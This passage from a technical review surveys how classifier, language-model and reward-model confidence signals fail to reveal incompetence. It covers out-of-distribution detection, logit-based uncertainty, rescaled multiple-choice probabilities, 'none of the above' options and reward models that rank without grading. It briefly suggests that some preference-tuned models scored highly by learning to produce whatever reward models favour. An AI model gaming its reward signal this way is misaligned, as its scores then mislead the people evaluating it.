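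A text classifier did even worse by this measure. It was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and over 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets passed its threshold. But one of those datasets, SNLI, has the same task and the same three labels, so the classifier may have labelled many of its examples correctly. Passing those examples isn't clearly a mistake if the goal is to judge competence, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs is at best an indirect guide to it. Li and colleagues make a related point about images from a different hospital, where a user may want the classifier to cope with the change rather than report it.

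The problem shrinks slowly as models get larger. To estimate the error that no feature-based or logit-based method could remove, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. On categories close to those in ImageNet, more than 5% error remained even for the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model pre-trained on internet-scale data. This is consistent with the near-perfect scores of Pearce and colleagues' pre-trained networks, because those networks had to detect images from unrelated datasets.

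Ensembles are another popular remedy. An engineer trains several networks and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Bayesian methods similarly keep a range of plausible weights for one network. Li and colleagues object that more training data narrows this range and reduces the disagreement, although an airplane is as foreign to a cat-and-dog classifier as before. They tested this with a three-label Bayesian final layer. As the training set grew, its detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

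### Token probabilities in language models

A low top probability is even harder to interpret in a language model, which applies softmax to its whole vocabulary, because several next tokens may be acceptable. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked a Llama 2 model to name a US president. The most likely first token of the name had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had many correct names to choose from. When the model was asked about the future of the universe, its top token had a much higher probability, which the researchers attribute to the model having only one hypothesis available.

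Softmax probabilities don't show how much training data supports them. A model that has met a question three times, with answers a, b and c, can produce the same probabilities as one that has met it 3,000 times with answers in those same three groups. The second training history gives far more reason to trust the output.

Their measure, LogTokU, tries to recover the amount of evidence from the logits. It takes the K largest logits, α₁ to α_K, and treats each as an amount of evidence for its token. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is then:

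EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

For two tokens with logits of 20 and 18, EU is 2/40, or 0.05. For logits of 30 and 28, it falls to 2/60, or 0.033, although the softmax probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases. AU measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the tokens. High AU with low EU suggests that there are several good answers, while high AU with high EU suggests that the model has little evidence for any answer. A token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU), and the score for a whole answer is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens.

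On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LogTokU ranked right answers above wrong ones with AUROCs from 69.7% to 79.8% across six Llama models, beating the best alternative by 2.4 to 7.5 points. Ma and colleagues also used EU alone to decide when a model should add a second emotion label to a tweet, gaining a point if the label was right and losing one if it was wrong. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the normalized score was 86.2%, against 74.9% for the best alternative. The raw logits evidently contained useful information, but both tests compare outputs from a single model, so neither shows that a given EU means the same thing in two different models.

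### Reading the raw logits

One objection to LogTokU, and to other methods that read the level of the logits, is that training does not anchor that level. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers and language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct option. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change that probability, so it doesn't change the loss.

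Ma and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that training does constrain the scale of the logits. They split cross-entropy into a term that resembles the loss used to train evidence-based classifiers and further terms that appear to penalize large logits. The split is valid algebra, but the terms still add up to the original loss, which doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount. Any effect of such a shift on one term is therefore canceled by the others. The gradient for each logit is its probability, minus 1 if it belongs to the correct token, and these gradients always sum to zero, so a training example exerts no direct pull on the overall level of its logits. The level may still end up correlated with experience, since examples share the same weights and engineers often add penalties on large weights, but cross-entropy doesn't guarantee it.

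Vision researchers had used raw logits earlier. The energy score is E = −log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), so larger logits give lower energy, and low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar image with a photograph of a house number from another dataset. Softmax confidence was 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. This difference is useful if it holds across images, but *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) shows that it may not. A network could add a different constant to all its logits for each input, which would leave every label probability unchanged but could stop the energies from tracking how common the inputs are.

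Some methods try to reduce unwanted variation in the level of the logits. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each label's average logit on familiar data, because training leaves some labels with persistently larger logits than others. This removes fixed differences between labels, but not shifts that vary from one input to the next. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes NODE-SAFE, which instead intervenes during training by limiting how much the sum and overall size of the logits can vary.

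It is unclear whether raw-logit scores work because they capture the logits' overall level. Pearce and colleagues found that the labels' weight vectors have roughly equal lengths and evenly spread directions. If this held exactly, the vectors would sum to zero, so the logits for any image would average about zero and the largest logit would roughly equal its lead over the average. Softmax preserves the gaps between logits, so the largest logit would then summarize information that the softmax output also contains.

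*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this reading. Its score, LogitGap, is the largest logit minus the average of the next-largest ones, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that passed a threshold set to let through 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. CLIP is trained on captioned images, and ResNet-50 is an ordinary image classifier.

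| Score | Does a shared shift change it? | CLIP on ImageNet | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 78.8% | 37.2% |
| Largest logit | Yes | 77.5% | 48.2% |
| Energy | Yes | 81.6% | 48.3% |
| LogitGap | No | 75.2% | 34.9% |

Plain softmax clearly beat both raw-logit scores on CIFAR-10 at this threshold, although all three AUROCs were within 0.2 points of each other. Neither the training loss nor the published results give a general reason to prefer raw logits, so anyone who wants to use them needs to test them on the particular model.

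Energy is easier to interpret when engineers train its level directly. They can fine-tune a classifier on familiar images and a collection of outliers, pushing energy below one limit for the familiar images and above a higher limit for the outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible energy under this training is a linear function of the probability that the input is familiar. With limits of −25 and −7, for example, an energy of −16 would mean even odds that the input is familiar. The score is now a trained outlier detector, but what it learns to treat as an outlier still depends on the collection. Rashid and colleagues tested energy fine-tuning on noise multiplied by 10,000, and on four of five datasets all of the noise passed as familiar.

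### Adding a class for everything else

The more direct fix is to add a "none of these" label and train the classifier on outliers. The classifier can then reject inputs that fit no known class, but the ReLU theorem still applies if the new label is an ordinary one. Its logit grows linearly like the others, and far from the data any of them may grow fastest, so the classifier can still assign an unfamiliar input to a known class with high confidence.

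Rashid and colleagues change how the extra logit grows. Their method, PreLoad, computes it by squaring each final-layer activation, multiplying the squares by weights that must be positive, and adding the results. If the activations grow in proportion to *t*, a known label's logit might be 2t and the extra logit 0.1t². At t = 10 the known label's logit is larger (20 versus 10), but at t = 30 the extra logit is larger (90 versus 60), and the gap keeps growing. They prove that confidence in a known label cannot approach 1 as an input moves infinitely far away. For ReLU networks, they also prove that "none of these" eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction.

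With PreLoad, none of the multiplied noise passed as familiar on any of the five datasets. With an ordinary "none" label, the average share that passed ranged from 0% to 80%, and results varied widely between training runs. The guarantee made little difference on real images, though. For CIFAR-10, 51.1% of unfamiliar images passed with standard training, 5.7% with an ordinary "none" label and 6.0% with PreLoad. Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from adding the label and training it on 300,000 random images.

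That makes the choice of outliers critical, and the benefit can be narrow. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Instead of adding a class, outlier exposure trains the network to give all known classes equal probability on outliers. It improved detection on most of their benchmarks but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

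*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates an extra logit from the network's features, without using outliers. It finds the main directions in which the features of training images vary, then measures how much of a new image's features lies outside those directions. It scales this amount to match a typical largest logit and includes it in the softmax. For logits of (2, 0, 0), an extra logit of 4 would get a probability of 0.85, while for (12, 10, 10) it would get less than 0.001, so the level of the original logits now affects the result. On four difficult sets of unfamiliar images, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.9% with one large model, against 86.6% for the best alternative. Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage over simpler scores when they tested it on other models and datasets. ViM also depends on unfamiliar images having different features from training images. In the network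 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, a dog would get about the same extra logit as a cat.

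## Probabilities over a fixed list of answers

A multiple-choice question limits a language model much as a fixed set of labels limits a classifier. A program that asks such questions usually reads the model's probability for each answer letter, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. Each rescaled value is a conditional probability, the chance that an option is right if one of the listed options is right.

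Suppose a model answers two questions, and the first token of its reply has these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D | All other tokens | Rescaled confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Question 2 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

On the second question, the model would almost never have started its reply with a letter. The other 99% of the probability might be on "None", because no option is right, or on "The", as in "The answer is A". Rescaling the letter probabilities discards that 99% in both cases.

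The full probability has two factors:

P(A is right) = P(A is right | a right answer is listed) × P(a right answer is listed)

Rescaled confidence can at best estimate the probability that A is right if the list contains a right answer. If that probability is 0.80 but the probability that the list contains a right answer is only 0.30, the overall probability that A is right is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24.

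*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) uses rescaled confidence to decide which questions a model should leave blank on Spain's medical residency exam. Exam writers normally include a right answer, so the probability that the list contains it is close to 1, and the method loses little by leaving that factor out. The same score would be much riskier for a doctor who lists four possible diagnoses and omits the real one.

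*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) describes a program that simulates survey responses by looking for answer letters among a model's 20 most likely first tokens. If no letter has a usable probability, the program assigns every option the same probability. The output is then the same whether the model gave the options equal probabilities or didn't offer any of them.

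### Three commercial decision models

Decision models answer questions with fixed options by returning probabilities instead of text. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) recommends the company's decision model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, for routing requests, classifying inputs and choosing an agent's next action. Rushab Munot's *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (October 2026) compares GPT-6 Luna Decisions with Jev and Liquid AI's d1.

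Each model received the same 30,457 requests, drawn from three datasets. In MetaTool, the options are software tools that might help with a user's query. In HotpotQA, they are passages that might support the answer to a question. In ECtHR, they are articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state might have violated, given the facts of a case.

Munot made lists with no right answer by leaving out every correct option and using either the example's own wrong options or random options from elsewhere in the dataset. Some lists also included "none of the above". Each cell below gives the mean top probability for lists without "none of the above", then how often the model picked "none of the above" when it was available.

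| Options in the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random | 0.78; 95% | 0.74; 98% | 0.79; 93% |
| HotpotQA, random | 0.58; 100% | 0.49; 100% | 0.71; 100% |
| MetaTool, own wrong options | 0.80; not tested | 0.77; not tested | 0.78; not tested |
| HotpotQA, own wrong options | 0.61; 84% | 0.67; 88% | 0.65; 79% |
| ECtHR, own wrong options | 0.83; 37% | 0.87; 7% | 0.87; 17% |

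When "none of the above" was not an option, mean confidence was 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA and 0.74 to 0.87 on the other two datasets, although every answer was wrong. Ordinary calibration tests would not have revealed this, because the three models' calibration errors were only 1 to 3 percentage points on ECtHR cases with exactly one violated article. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) likewise found a median calibration error of 0.028 for Jev's choice probabilities on ordinary datasets.

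The random HotpotQA lists are the clearest case of the answer format causing the blindness. All three models rejected every list when given the option, so they could recognize that nothing fitted, but the original format didn't allow that answer. Adding the option helped much less on the legal cases. People bring these cases because they believe a state violated the Convention, so some article probably looks relevant even when the court finds no violation. To reject the whole list, a model then has to judge the merits of the case.

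Of the three models, only GPT-6 Luna Decisions could refuse to answer. It refused 46% of the lists of random options, compared with 4% of most other lists. When Munot resent one refused request with "none of the above" or a fitting passage added, the model answered it. Refusal therefore seems to work as an unlisted failure option, but it comes without a reason or probabilities. The model's confidence figures in the table cover only the lists it answered.

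Even when the list contains a right answer, the probabilities partly reflect the list's layout. Munot gave the models five identical copies of a correct option, so each copy should have received a probability of 0.20. The average gap between the most and least probable copies was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 for the other two models, which mostly chose the first copy.

Developers can avoid a shared list by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, so the model can answer "no" to all of them. This removes the assumption that one option is right, but Munot found that it made the models worse at identifying the exact set of correct options in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Jev also answers "yes" too often when asked which of 28 emotions a text expresses, because it answers each question without access to the others.

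### A possible missing third answer

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) suggests that a failure option may already have been removed from Jev's true-or-false probabilities. The study used 365 questions whose exact probabilities follow from the information given, such as the chance of drawing a certain object from a box. Jev's probabilities were off by 0.08 on average in its dedicated yes-or-no format, and by 0.24 when the same questions offered "True" and "False" as a list.

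Porcedda could explain much of the difference by assuming that Jev drops a third share, "uncertain", and rescales the other two. If the shares are 0.400 true, 0.367 uncertain and 0.233 false, the reported probability of "True" is 0.400 / 0.633, or 0.632. Suppose a wrong action costs 100 and passing the case to a person costs 45. At 0.632, acting as if the statement is true has an expected cost of 36.8, so a program would act. But if the uncertain share might belong to either side, the probability of "True" could be as low as 0.400. The expected cost of acting could then be as high as 60, and passing the case on would be safer.

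Porcedda acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. The uncertain share comes from a curve fitted to Jev's answers on a ten-level truth scale, and an ordinary distortion of the probabilities could produce a similar curve. Reversing the distortion cut the average error to 0.12, which is useful whether or not Jev represents a third answer internally.

### "None of the above" in language models

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the same option on 28 language models that write out their answers. They used questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer, accuracy generally fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the phrase replaced a wrong answer instead, the models ranked in nearly the same order as before.

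Some of the lost accuracy may come from the questions. If the right answer, "a fetus", is removed, "an embryo" can look close enough. Tam and colleagues used a language model to filter out such questions, but it agreed with human judgments on only 72.4% of a sample. Students also did worse when the right answer was removed, with average scores falling from 0.61 to 0.42 in an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite.

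The average probability that GPT-4o-mini assigned to its selected letter fell by only about 0.03 when "None of the above" became the right answer. A threshold on that probability would have caught few of the additional errors.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, measured separately whether models could solve a problem and whether they could reject a list of wrong answers. They gave models arithmetic word problems in which the right choice was always "Something else". GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the problems but chose "Something else" on only 16.7%. Weaker models often worked out the right number, failed to find it in the list, and recalculated until they reached a number that was there. But GPT-4o chose "Something else" 97.7% of the time.

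Newer models still make this mistake, though less often in mathematics. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from ten-option mathematics questions and let models reply "ABSTAIN". They told the models that there might be no valid option and that a wrong choice would lose points. GPT-5 was 98.3% accurate on the original questions but still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time with the right answer removed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 96.7% and 20.7%. Lack of knowledge explains little of this, because the models still chose a wrong option 10.2% and 19.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly in every earlier run.

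The wording of the prompt mattered, but the size of the penalty made almost no difference. On questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9.1% when the prompt also explained that the list might contain no valid answer. GPT-5-mini did worse outside mathematics, choosing a wrong option on 46.5% of questions from a mix of subjects. Tam and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and then check whether it is listed, while in subjects such as business ethics it has to weigh the options against one another.

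Video questions seem especially difficult. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models picked "None of the above" on only 8% to 41% of questions with no right answer, while their confidence stayed close to its usual level. Showing the models more frames improved their accuracy on normal questions but made them less likely to reject a list with no right answer. Asking Qwen3-VL to check each option step by step raised its rejection rate from 17% to 48% but made its replies much longer.

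### How much a failure option tells the user

A model that always chose "none of the above" would pass all of these tests. To judge whether the choice is informative, a tester also needs to know how often the model makes it when a right answer is present. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how often models chose it with and without a right answer present, using questions about long passages that the models answered with little or no extended reasoning.

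| Model | Chose "none" when no right answer was listed | Chose "none" when one was listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44% | 15% |

A blind signal would have the same rate in both columns, so none of these four models is fully blind in practice. But the "none" option is far from reliable. If one list in ten had no right answer, only about 36% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's "none" answers would be correct. About 1.4% of its other answers would come from lists with no right answer, compared with 10% of all its answers.

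The failures were more severe when Eltahir and colleagues combined the options for five questions into one list and told the models they could answer "none", but didn't print it as an option. Qwen3-8B chose a listed option for 99.8% of the questions that had no right answer. Printing "none" as an option in each separate question reduced such errors for all eleven text models, but made ten of them more likely to reject a list that did contain the answer. Training has a similar drawback. After Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with this option, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong.

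A failure option makes it possible for the probabilities to show a model's incompetence, and these experiments measure how often they still fail to show it. "None of the above" covers only one kind of failure, because it means only that the list contains no right answer. A model that cannot identify a right answer that is on the list needs a different option, such as "ABSTAIN" or "I will get this wrong".

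When a question has no agreed right answer, a fixed list of answers can hide what a model would otherwise recommend. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) added a "None of the above" option with room for another recommendation. Models chose it in 19% of responses about escalation and 39% of responses on other topics, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions. Human annotators who compare AI responses face the same limit if they cannot reject all of them.

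### Why rescaling can still help

Despite these problems, rescaling often improves discrimination, but how much depends heavily on the model. Averaged over Xie and colleagues' seven tasks, it raised AUROC from 0.538 to 0.748 for Gemma-3-4B, but only from 0.791 to 0.792 for GLM-4-9B. They describe the improvement as consistent across all models and tasks, but their detailed results include a few small losses. For Qwen3-30B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.778.

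Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) write in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that the discarded probability goes to spaces, punctuation or the opening words of an explanation. In one test, Mistral-7B labelled the sentiment of sentences under a prompt with altered output-format instructions, which often lead a model to put probability on other words that come before the label. Its calibration error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after rescaling. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the choice between raw and rescaled probabilities changed the calibration error by an average of 0.149.

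Rescaling can therefore improve discrimination on one set of questions and hide failure on another. Xie and colleagues' classification tasks always list a right answer, so P(a right answer is listed) is one and rescaling removes mostly noise. In Munot's altered lists, that probability is zero, which rescaled confidence cannot reflect.

For open-ended answers, Xie and colleagues use a yes-or-no check, which keeps the benefit of rescaling and can still show failure because "No" is one of its outcomes. On grade-school mathematics problems, rescaling the raw probability of "Yes" raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC from 0.657 to 0.773.

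## Reward models that rank but do not grade

People who compare two AI responses choose from a fixed list of options, which usually doesn't include "both are bad". Most reward models learn from these choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items by paired comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its free constant

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about annotators that lead to the formula. Every response y to a prompt x has a fixed true quality, r(x, y). An annotator perceives that quality with some personal error and picks the response that seems better. The difference between the errors for two responses follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal bell curve. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then a sigmoid of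 the difference in quality:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

To train a reward model, engineers replace the unknown qualities with the network's scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))))]

Now add a constant c(x) to every score. It can differ from prompt to prompt, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt:

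[r(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + c(x)] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The constant cancels, so the loss stays the same whatever c(x) is.

Suppose two responses to one prompt have true qualities of 3 and 1, two responses to another have −5 and −7, and anything below 0 is unacceptable. The gap is 2 in both cases, so annotators prefer the better response with the same probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. Both responses in the first pair are acceptable and both in the second are unacceptable, but the comparisons look the same. Hiring more annotators would make the estimate of 0.88 more precise, but it wouldn't show which pair is unacceptable.

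*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends recalibrating reward scores before using them for routing or safety checks. A single formula for converting scores to probabilities won't be enough if c(x) varies a lot, because a score of 4 might mean "excellent" on one prompt and "useless" on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure. Accuracy on pairs from the same prompt doesn't measure c(x), though, because the constant cancels there too.

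Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models, uses the same formula to rate the models. Sun and colleagues cite more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, enough to measure each model's rating well. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to predict the response's score from features it shares with other responses, including responses to other prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, such a network's scores converge to the true qualities up to an additive constant. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts.

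### Best-of-N when every draft is bad

The free constant doesn't affect which draft best-of-N selects, but the procedure returns a "best" draft even when all of them are bad. If 2% of a model's drafts for a hard prompt are acceptable, the probability that a sample of 16 contains no acceptable draft is 0.98^16, or about 72%.

The chance of getting at least one acceptable draft rises slowly with the number of drafts. With 32 drafts, the probability that none is acceptable is still 52%, and it takes 114 drafts to get it below 10%. Even if there is an acceptable draft, the reward model still has to rank it first.

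Generating more drafts also makes a fixed cutoff less strict, even when a score of zero does mean "barely acceptable", because picking the highest-scoring draft favors drafts the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores 5% of unacceptable drafts above zero, independently of one another. The probability that at least one of 16 unacceptable drafts passes is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%.

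### Letting annotators reject everything

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add the missing entry to the annotator's list. Annotators can choose one of the responses or reject them all, which economists who study consumer choice call the "outside option". Each response's score R is now its quality minus the quality at which annotators would rather reject everything for that prompt. The probability of choosing response i is:

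P(choose i) = e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(Rⱼ))

The 1 in the denominator is e^0, the contribution of the outside option, whose score is always zero. A constant added to all the other scores no longer cancels. With a rejection threshold of 0, the two earlier prompts now produce very different choices:

| True qualities | Choose the better response | Choose the worse response | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
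| 3 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| −5 and −7 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

The score is also the logarithm of P(choose i) / P(reject all), so a positive score means that annotators are more likely to choose response i than to reject all the responses. The quality needed to score above zero depends on the prompt and the annotators. People may accept small errors in a story that they would reject in a factual answer.

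Engineers can easily shift the zero point by balancing the data. Suppose annotators reject both responses in 20% of comparisons, and an engineer duplicates those comparisons until they make up a third of the training set. By Rho and Lee's formula for this bias, every score falls by log 2, or 0.69, and barely acceptable responses now get negative scores. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for "neither response is valid", but its creators removed those examples before training.

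Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. They had a tiny language model (270 million parameters) continue the openings of reviews. A continuation counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier labeled it positive. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected drafts improved, but false acceptances (unacceptable drafts that the reward model scored above zero) rose from 104 to 210.

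Their guardrail raises its cutoff as the number of drafts grows. They collect scores from prompts where acceptable drafts are very rare, and choose the cutoff so that the best of N drafts is as likely to fail it as a single draft is to score below zero. If 90% of single drafts score below zero, for example, the cutoff for 16 drafts is about the 99.3rd percentile, because 0.9934^16 is 0.90. In the main test, the system wrote 16 drafts and stopped if the best one scored above 0.599. Otherwise it wrote 16 more, and the best of all 32 had to score above 0.748.

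False acceptances fell by 70%, from 210 to 63, and the average quality of the selected drafts barely changed, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the guardrail also rejected 548 acceptable drafts instead of 74, so the share of acceptable drafts that passed fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. That trade-off is reasonable if a person can take over the rejected cases, but not if users get no answer.

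The experiment doesn't show how much the outside option helped. The baseline seems to use the same reward model with a cutoff of zero, and a faster version of the two-batch procedure that also kept the cutoff at zero had 225 false acceptances. The reduction therefore came from making the cutoff stricter. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would have had no zero point to use as a starting cutoff.

The test was also very favourable to the method. All the labels came from a simulated annotator that followed the choice formula exactly and had the same rejection threshold for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether the model can learn thresholds that vary. The guardrail relies on the reward model to find the hard prompts used to set the cutoff. If the reward model wrongly scores many drafts for a prompt as acceptable, that prompt never counts as hard.

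### Levels that the loss did not require

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that reward scores are quite useful for comparing responses to different prompts. They would be nearly useless for this if c(x) were arbitrary in practice. The study used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that an annotator had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It pooled all 1,512 responses and kept the 30% with the highest reward scores, much as an engineer might filter training data. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and perfect selection 3.73. Selecting with each of six reward models gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33.

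The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, written by two small language models. This cancels c(x) exactly and leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a similar group average. The average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, whereas removing c(x) should have improved the selection if c(x) were noise.

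Three of the six models were trained only on pairs, and they lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points. The largest loss erased about three quarters of that model's advantage over random selection. The three models trained on ratings lost 0.07, 0.13 and 0.15 points.

In a controlled experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of Qwen3, an open language model, only on the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to both scores would not have changed this loss, but subtracting the baseline lowered the average rating of the selected responses from 3.18 to 3.02.

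Trained reward models carry information about the absolute quality of responses, which their loss doesn't require. The most likely reason is that they score all responses using the same features. If a model learns from many comparisons to score a response lower for making an unsupported claim, it will probably lower both scores when both responses make such claims. The models do seem to judge responses against their prompts. With the real prompts, the correlations between a prompt's average reward score and its average human rating lay between 0.40 and 0.58. When the researchers put one generic instruction in place of every prompt, the correlations dropped to between −0.03 and 0.15.

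This means that a pair-trained reward model's scores can be informative across prompts. Training on pairs doesn't anchor the scores to a common scale, but the model's form doesn't prevent them from carrying that information. An engineer who wants the best third of a dataset should probably use the raw scores, but their advantage over baseline-adjusted scores may not carry over to a model trained on the selected data. In a preliminary test, models trained on responses chosen with either kind of score did equally well.

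Keeping the top 30% is still a ranking, so it would return 30% of the responses even if all of them were terrible. An alarm needs a fixed cutoff. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a cutoff that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer, it kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. A good cutoff would also keep more responses if they were better, but for one model, the share of kept responses rated below 2 rose from 0.4% to 8.0%. The two datasets also had different annotators and rating rules, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the reward model.

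Much of the variation in level also seems unrelated to quality. In HelpSteer2, the average human rating varies between prompts hardly more than chance would produce, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts. The free constant can't be the only cause, since the models trained on ratings had the same problem.

Reward models can also distinguish a stronger system from a weaker one. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, averaged the scores that five reward models gave to many language models' answers to the same 805 questions. The averages rose with the language models' Chatbot Arena ratings. Because every system answers the same prompts, c(x) adds the same amount to each average and cancels when the averages are compared. An engineer could therefore compare a system's average with that of a system of known quality, using the same prompts and reward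 model. Without such a reference, a system's average score is much harder to interpret.

Even when models answer the same prompts, comparing their reward scores can rank them wrongly. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned on preference data, sometimes scored above much stronger models. Zhu and colleagues found that the overrated models had all gone through this kind of tuning, which may have taught them to produce whatever reward models score highly. They corrected the overrated model's scores with a constant that made its predicted win rate match its Arena rating, then retrained the reward models on the corrected preferences. This improved one reward model's accuracy on chat questions from 68.7% to 73.9%. The correction doesn't supply a zero point, because Arena ratings also come from paired comparisons, and adding 500 to all of them would predict the same results.

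### Labels that fix the level

Whether the level of a reward score means anything by design depends on what annotators can express.

| What annotators provide | Example | What the loss leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons within a prompt | "A is better than B" | A constant for each prompt |
| Comparisons across prompts | "This recipe is a better answer than that essay" | One constant for all prompts |
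| Ratings of single responses | "2 out of 4" | Nothing |
| Rating gaps plus each prompt's average rating | "A is 2 points better, and their average is 2" | Nothing |
| Comparisons with an option to reject | "I would use neither" | Nothing |

Comparisons between responses to different prompts fix the prompts' constants relative to one another, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons for a different reason, to reduce labeling errors. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators mislabel many pairs. Mixing prompts produces larger differences in quality. In their simplified model with normally distributed quality, doubling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%. Across six language models and two datasets, training on cross-prompt pairs made reward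 models better at best-of-N selection, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality.

Those experiments don't show that the scores became comparable across prompts, because best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt. The labels also came from another reward model. If that model had learned from ordinary same-prompt pairs, its arbitrary constant for each prompt would have affected every cross-prompt label. Even perfect cross-prompt labels would leave one arbitrary constant for the whole scale, so they could show that one prompt's responses are worse than another's, but not that either set is unacceptable.

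Ratings remove the last constant. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that a model which predicts individual ratings accurately will also predict preferences between pairs accurately. The reverse doesn't hold. For responses with true ratings of 3 and 1, scores of −5 and −7 give the right gap but are both 8 points too low. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error into two parts to make this visible:

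average squared error = error within the prompt + (average score − average rating)²

For this pair, the first part is 0 and the second is (−6 − 2)² = 64. A loss based on gaps contains only the first part.

The researchers used the split to test how much a prompt's average rating matters. They compared three versions of Qwen3, all of which learned the rating gaps within each prompt. One also learned each prompt's average rating, one learned averages shuffled between prompts, and one learned no averages. The researchers then kept the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts.

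| Training target | Pairs ranked correctly | Average rating of kept responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps and correct averages | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Gaps and shuffled averages | 74.7% | 3.234 |
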